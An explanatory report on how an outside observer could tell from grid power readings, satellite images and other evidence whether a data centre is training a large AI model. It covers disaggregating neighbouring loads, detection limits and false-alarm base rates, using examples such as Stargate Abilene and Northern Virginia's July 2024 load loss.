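The loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024 shows that a correlation can be misleading. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues write that data centres at 25 to 30 substations in Northern Virginia disconnected after a single transmission fault. Readings from those substations would have fallen almost together, giving a Synchronization Index close to 1. The shared cause was a voltage disturbance, so the event is no evidence that the sites were training one model.

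### Did the computing stop, or only the grid supply?

Many data centres switch to batteries and then diesel generators when the grid voltage falls, and their servers keep running, so the event is not evidence that 1,500 MW of computing stopped.

As Albustami and colleagues showed, a meter at the point of interconnection may not distinguish this from a real drop in computing. In steady conditions, it records only a product:

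**current from the grid = share of equipment connected × current that all the equipment would need**

A disconnection is easier to tell from a fall in computing at the moment the current changes. Protective equipment can cut the current within milliseconds, while a fall in computing reaches the grid more slowly because of the power supplies' stored energy and controls. But the difference is small. When three of the ten sections in one simulated facility disconnected, a change in computing could reproduce the event to within 3% of the lost current. Albustami and colleagues' predictions of facility current were wrong by as much as 22%, so they couldn't have relied on a difference that small.

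The proposed additional readings of the computing load must not fall when the grid supply does. Power at the facility's input is unsuitable because it drops whether the computing load or the grid supply falls. Power at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is suitable because the UPS keeps supplying the servers from its batteries. Separate readings for each section of the building can also show which section disconnected.

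Suppose site A draws 300 MW before a fault and 180 MW afterwards. Its UPS readings show less computing, and a model fitted to earlier events predicts that the site would draw 240 MW if everything were still connected. The share of the load still connected is therefore 180 ÷ 240, or 75%. Of the 120 MW drop, 60 MW comes from the fall in computing and 60 MW from the switch to backup supply.

In simulations where computing fell by 10 to 40% but nothing disconnected, 47 to 86% of cases looked like disconnections without these workload data. With the data, the method correctly classified every case it accepted for two data centre designs once the voltage had recovered. Its estimates of the disconnected load were off by at most 7% of the earlier power. The method was less accurate for a cryptocurrency mine, and it gives no answer outside the conditions it was calibrated for. Albustami and colleagues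 have not yet tested it on a real facility.

An outside observer without UPS readings could check the voltage nearby. Protective equipment usually acts after the voltage has been low for a short time, which in some of the simulations meant below 70 to 80% of normal for 50 to 120 milliseconds. A sudden loss of load without such a dip is more likely to come from a change in computing, although the operator could also be testing its generators.

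### Recorders and the coming standards

NERC has documented further events since July 2024 in which a gigawatt or more of computing load left the grid within seconds. In May 2026 it issued a top-level alert calling for disturbance recorders, which would let whoever holds the recordings distinguish each facility's current from its neighbours'.

The recorders need to sample quickly. When Albustami and colleagues reduced their simulated measurements to 60 a second, the rate of a typical phasor measurement unit, many cases without a disconnection looked like disconnections during the fault. This happened in six of 11 such cases in one set of tests and ten of 20 in another, even with workload data.

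NERC must file standards for such loads with FERC by 31 December 2026, and FERC must approve them before they become binding. Facilities don't yet have to share the event logs that would show when a UPS switched to backup supply. Those logs alone wouldn't show how much of the drop came from a simultaneous change in computing.

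## When do neighbouring loads make the answer unreliable, and what extra information helps?

An operator with a disturbance recorder on each facility's line can assign most changes in load to a particular customer. An outside observer of site A seldom has such recordings. Some mixtures of loads are also impossible to separate, however precise the readings are.

### Two flat loads behind one meter

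Suppose the observer has subtracted the mill and the town perfectly, which leaves 550 MW for site A and data centre B. Both draw constant power, so these explanations fit the data equally well:

| Site A | Data centre B | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 250 MW | 550 MW |
| 250 MW | 300 MW | 550 MW |
| 400 MW | 150 MW | 550 MW |

A year of readings wouldn't help if each one gave the same 550 MW total for the two loads. *Complexity of Power Draws for Load Disaggregation* (2015) describes the same problem in a household, where a kettle and a coffee machine have the same power draw, so the total is the same whichever one is on. The problem grows with the number of machines. Sixteen machines that can each be on or off have 65,536 possible combinations, but if each draws 5 MW when on, there are only 17 possible totals, and 12,870 of the combinations add up to 40 MW.

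Loads that vary are just as hard to separate if they vary in the same way. Suppose both data centres use more power for cooling in hot weather:

site A = a₀ + a₁ × temperature

data centre B = b₀ + b₁ × temperature

total = (a₀ + b₀) + (a₁ + b₁) × temperature

The observer can work out the two sums in brackets but not the four individual numbers in them. If the total rises by 40 MW on a day that is 10°C warmer, site A may account for 10 MW or 30 MW of the rise. The same problem arises if both sites cut their load when electricity is expensive. *Plug and Play! A Simple, Universal Model for Energy Disaggregation* (2014) notes that methods for recognising household appliances by their electrical signatures depend greatly on how unique those signatures are.

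Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, calculate an upper limit on the success of any such method. They take two possible explanations of a combined reading and work out how often the best possible rule would choose the right one. If the errors follow a bell curve and both explanations are equally likely beforehand, their result for a single reading is equivalent to:

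**best possible success rate = Φ(d ÷ 2)**

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the difference between the totals that the two explanations predict, divided by the error. At the shared substation, with the 55 MW error from the earlier subtraction, the limits are:

| Explanations to choose between | Difference in the total | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Site A draws 300 MW and B 250 MW, or the reverse | 0 | 50% |
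| Site A draws 300 or 250 MW | 50 MW | 68% |
| Site A draws 300 or 200 MW | 100 MW | 82% |
| Site A draws 300 MW or nothing | 300 MW | 99.7% |

In the first case, the observer can do no better than guessing at random. The limits assume that the observer knows exactly what each explanation predicts and how large the errors usually are, so a real observer would do worse.

### Neighbours that rise and fall together

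Whether fluctuating neighbours hide a change at site A depends on how much they have in common. As an illustration, suppose that site A's power swings by 60 MW and that 16 neighbours each fluctuate by 5 MW. If the neighbours are independent, their fluctuations partly cancel:

√16 × 5 MW = 20 MW

If they all rise and fall together, the fluctuations simply add up:

16 × 5 MW = 80 MW

Site A's swing is three times the background in the first case and smaller than the background in the second. Between these extremes, if every pair of neighbours has the same correlation ρ:

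**combined fluctuation = 5 MW × √(16 + 16 × 15 × ρ)**

A correlation of only 0.1 between neighbouring loads raises their combined fluctuation from 20 to 32 MW, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 58 MW, about as large as site A's swing. Twelve neighbours moving in step would produce the same 60 MW fluctuation as 144 independent ones.

Electricity prices can make neighbouring loads rise and fall together. According to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), miners in areas with fluctuating prices use less electricity when wholesale prices are high. Many also join demand-response programmes, such as one in Texas that enrolled up to 1,530 MW of industrial load. If several of site A's neighbours belonged to such a programme, their loads could all drop in the same hour, and site A's might drop too.

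How much a neighbouring load interferes depends on what the observer wants to know. A group of mines that shuts down for an afternoon can ruin an hourly estimate of site A's power, but it hardly affects a search for a training cycle that repeats every second. A machine that switches on and off once a second can ruin that search, but it hardly affects the hourly estimate.

### When longer observation helps

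Averaging many readings reduces only the part of the error that changes from one reading to the next. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ, then after n readings:

**error of the average = error of one reading × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]**

Suppose the observer estimates site A's power once a day with an error of 55 MW. If the errors are independent, the average over 30 days has an error of about 10 MW. If their correlation is 0.5, the error is still 40 MW after 30 days and 39 MW after 1,000.

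More frequent readings can also share the same error. If the observer's figure for the town's load is wrong for a whole hour, sixty readings in that hour aren't sixty independent estimates. A longer record is most useful when it includes an event that affects only one load, such as a strike at the mill, and one such event may be more informative than months of ordinary readings.

Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test for a training cycle has a similar limit. A five-minute window adds to the evidence if its p-value is below 0.25 and reduces it if the p-value is above 0.25. The p-value is roughly the share of windows without a large training run that would score at least as high.

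In simulations of disguised training, the most effective disguise was to randomly vary the amount of work in each iteration while keeping the average the same. The test caught 44% of 200 such runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the runs it missed, the evidence didn't grow on average, so running the test longer would not have caught them.

A harmless neighbour can also cause a false alarm if the observation runs long enough. Suppose a neighbour's machinery has a faint rhythm that gives every window a p of 0.2. No single window would stand out, but each would multiply the evidence by 1.12, and the total would pass the alarm threshold of 1,000 after 62 windows, or just over five hours. The test's guarantee against false alarms assumes that windows without a large training run are independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that this may not hold at a real site,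 where some background signals could last for weeks. They recommend calibrating the test on recordings from the same facility when it isn't training.

### When most loads are not training

A test that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms if few of the loads are training. Suppose an observer tests 1,000 similar loads, of which 10 are training. These numbers are illustrative, as are the detection rate of 96% and the false-alarm rate of 1%, which match the simulated five-minute results:

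10 × 96% = 9.6 correct alarms

990 × 1% = 9.9 false alarms

Only about half of the alarms, 49%, would be correct. The same calculation in terms of odds is:

**odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)**

Before the test, the odds that a load is training are 1 to 99 (10 to 990). The alarm multiplies them by 96, which makes them 96 to 99. These odds are nearly even, but under the decision rule that Dong and colleagues use, the observer should still guess that a load which triggered the alarm isn't training.

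The share of alarms that are correct is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At 3%, which the small simulated sample doesn't rule out, only 24% would be correct. The share also depends on how well the observer has narrowed the list. If satellite images and permits had cut the 1,000 loads to 100 without losing any of the 10 that were training, 91% of the alarms would be correct.

Testing each flagged load again helps if the false alarms come from chance. About 0.1 of the 9.9 false alarms would remain after a second, independent test, compared with 9.2 of the correct alarms. But if five of the other 990 loads contain machinery with a regular cycle near one second, all five would trigger both tests, and 64% of the remaining alarms would be correct instead of 99%.

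Base rates are less of a problem for an observer who already knows that site A is an AI data centre. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that site A is training, one alarm from a meter on the site's own line would raise that to 99%, provided the false-alarm rate applies there. An alarm from the shared substation would be much weaker evidence about site A, because data centre B could have caused it.

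### Real loads that resemble an AI data centre

Cryptocurrency mines are the best-documented source of confusion. They fill large buildings or containers with computers that run day and night and need a lot of cooling. EIA estimated that the 101 American mines whose maximum use it knew could use 10,275 MW in total, or about 100 MW each on average. Koopmanschap and Barten wrongly attribute that total to all 137 mines EIA had identified. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines.

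An observer who wanted to exclude cryptocurrency mines from a search would have an incomplete and probably outdated list. Miners can load their equipment into containers and move to wherever electricity is cheaper. EIA planned a mandatory monthly survey in 2024 but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) still relied on EIA's count and cautioned that the map was not a complete inventory. It lists two bills before Congress that would address data collection from mines and data centres.

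The power used by Bitcoin mining worldwide is also uncertain. EIA cites a University of Cambridge index that put it at 19 GW at the end of January 2024, with bounds of 9.1 and 44 GW. An estimate this uncertain would be hard to use to correct a regional grid reading that included several mines.

One large, steady load can also replace another at the same site. In Rockdale, Texas, two Bitcoin mines that may each need up to 500 MW occupy the site of a former aluminium smelter. Smelters also run around the clock, so an observer with only a record of the load could easily have confused the smelter with the mines.

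Koopmanschap and Barten add chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses to the list. The closest look-alikes may be other data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, which is probably an undercount. Most ran ordinary computing, so the hypothetical search through 1,000 loads is close to the real scale of the problem.

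A site's response to electricity prices can help distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data centre. A site that keeps running through a severe price spike is less likely to be a mine, but one that cuts its power could be either, because some AI data centres also have agreements to reduce their load at peak demand.

### How small a data centre can an observer find?

Small data centres are harder to find because they resemble ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

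| Power | Approximate computing capacity | Typical cooling | What else has similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100 chips | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100 chips | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 0.1 MW | 100 H100 chips | Small units attached to a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

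A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with a floor area up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Several cooling towers beside a small building are therefore unusual and can suggest a data centre, though this clue is not available at 1 MW.

Joshua Clymer's image classifier, the basis for the 10 MW limit, missed all four sites below 10 MW in its sample (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time, so these misses don't show that small sites are undetectable. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

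Koopmanschap and Barten regard the test as evidence that satellites can find data centres of about 10 MW. They do not treat this as the smallest size an intelligence agency could find with more effort. They also assume that nobody has tried to hide the building.

The test covered finding sites, not inferring their activity. The size limit matters to an observer of site A mainly because they need a complete list of neighbours to subtract the other loads. If ten unnoticed 5 MW facilities shared the substation, the observer would attribute their 50 MW to site A.

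### What each kind of extra information can settle

| What the observer can't tell | Information that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How two flat loads divide a total | Meter readings from either one | Any other loads behind the same meter |
| How much all the neighbours draw | A dedicated meter at site A's connection | On-site generation and the type of computing |
| Which site caused a drop in load | A declared outage with exact times | The power of equipment that stayed on |
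| Whether loads share a cause, such as the weather | A controlled change at one site | The part of the load that didn't change |
| Whether a new building is in use | Repeated images, preferably thermal | How much power it draws |

**Meter readings from neighbours.** To estimate site A's load, the observer needs only the neighbours' total, not each neighbour's share. If one meter covered data centre B, the mill and the town, the observer could subtract its 600 MW reading from the substation's 900 MW. If both meters were accurate to 1%, their errors would be 6 MW and 9 MW, and the combined error in site A's load would be about 11 MW, compared with 55 MW when the neighbours are estimated separately.

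EIA could track cryptocurrency mining at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania because American power plants report their generation individually. It also knew that the miners arrived in 2021 and had earlier readings for comparison. The five plants' combined output rose sharply from that year, and they used a larger share of it on site. But EIA could link only a few of the 137 mines to plant records in this way.

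A dedicated meter on site A's own connection, with the same 1% accuracy, would have an error of only 3 MW, and the neighbours' power use would no longer matter. If the meter were fast enough to record the training cycle, it would also show that a regular pattern came through site A's connection, although a neighbour's pattern can appear there weakly through its effect on the shared voltage.

**Declared outages.** A neighbour's outage can be as informative as one at site A. If data centre B announces a shutdown and the substation reading falls by 250 MW at the stated time, the observer can attribute 250 MW of the 550 MW to B and the other 300 MW to A. As with an outage at site A, this works only if the whole site shut down.

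**A controlled change in load.** If site A's operator cooperates, an inspector can ask for small cuts at times chosen at random. Suppose site A cuts its power by 30 MW in 50 of 100 ten-minute periods, and the neighbours fluctuate independently by 20 MW from one period to the next. The difference between the average readings with and without the cut would have an error of:

20 MW × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 MW

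The inspector could therefore detect the 30 MW cut easily, even though it is barely larger than the neighbours' ordinary fluctuations. Random timing matters because it will not be correlated with the weather or the electricity price. A cut during a public demand-response event is a much worse test, since several neighbours may cut their load for the same payment.

A controlled change can also calibrate other instruments, for example by showing how much a fan deck cools when the site's power falls by a known amount. If the substation reading fell by 15 MW instead of 30, the inspector would have reason to look for a battery or a second grid connection. The inspector still couldn't distinguish the 270 MW that kept running from B's flat load.

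**Repeated images.** Later images can show when builders finished each part of a site, which helps an observer date a rise in electricity use. In a March entry, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes buildings 5 to 8 as complete and roofed but not yet confirmed as operational, and gives the campus an IT power of 421 MW. As of the latest image, from 27 July, Epoch AI lists the site as operational at 824 MW. Both figures are capacities, not measurements of power use.

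Epoch AI has only five high-resolution images of Abilene. Daily thermal images could reveal much more about changes in activity. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu says its planned group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, but this service has not been tested.

The most useful information is generally the hardest to obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state needs access to the airspace to use aircraft and the utility's cooperation to get power readings.

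### The six estimates for Abilene

An observer with several imperfect estimates can combine them. If six estimates each have an independent error of 30 MW, their average has an error of:

30 MW ÷ √6 ≈ 12 MW

The calculation changes if the estimates share an assumption:

**error of the average = √(shared error² + separate error² ÷ number of estimates)**

Suppose 24 MW of each estimate's error comes from a shared assumption and 18 MW is independent of the other estimates. Each estimate then has a total error of 30 MW, since √(24² + 18²) = 30. Averaging six estimates reduces the error only to about 25 MW, and adding more estimates that share the assumption could not reduce it below 24 MW.

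Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power capacity of each building at Stargate Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW, which it considered the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than averaging the estimates. The range is narrow enough to rule out a large mistake, such as confusing the type of cooling. But across eight buildings, the difference between the lowest and highest estimates is 408 MW, more than site A's entire load.

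The six power capacity figures aren't fully independent. Some come from direct reports, and others from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and AI chips. The chip model starts from the number of chips and the power of each server, so if it agrees with the cooling model, neither the chip count nor the fan count is likely to be badly wrong. But both models use an assumed peak PUE to calculate facility power. If Epoch AI used 1.4 in both and the true value was 1.25, both results would be 12% too high and would still agree.

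Epoch AI does seem to have used a value close to 1.4, based on its other figures. The 421 MW listed in March appears to cover the first four buildings, or about 105 MW of IT power each, and 147 MW is 1.4 times that. With a peak PUE of 1.25, the same IT power would imply a facility capacity of about 132 MW per building, below all six estimates. Alternatively, the 147 MW may be right and the IT figure too low. Metering power at both the grid connection and the servers would measure the ratio at that load, which another estimate with the same assumed PUE could not do.

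Direct reports can also share an origin. A press release, a news article and a database entry may all repeat one company's number. An observer who counted them as three independent sources would be far too confident in that number.

### Independent of what?

Whether two kinds of evidence count as independent depends on the mistake the observer is trying to avoid. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity, and vice versa. That is a good argument when the observer is trying not to miss a hidden data centre, but a much weaker one when the risk is mistaking a cryptocurrency mine for a data centre, since a mine also has both visible cooling equipment and a large, steady load.

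Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 buildings are AI data centres, and that all 10 pass both an image test and a power test. Each test also wrongly passes 5% of the other 990 buildings. If the errors are independent, only about 2.5 of those buildings pass both tests, so 80% of the buildings that pass both are AI data centres. If the errors are instead the same 50 mines in both tests, that share is about 17%, no better than with one test alone.

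Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements, including features built into chips, devices that record network traffic, power sensors, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. A technician's account of what the servers do could be wrong, but not for the same reasons as a power sensor's reading.

An observer without that access may tell a Bitcoin mine from an AI data centre better with equipment purchase records than with a second image. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bitcoin miners now use chips designed for mining, so a large order of AI chips for the site would be hard to explain as mining.
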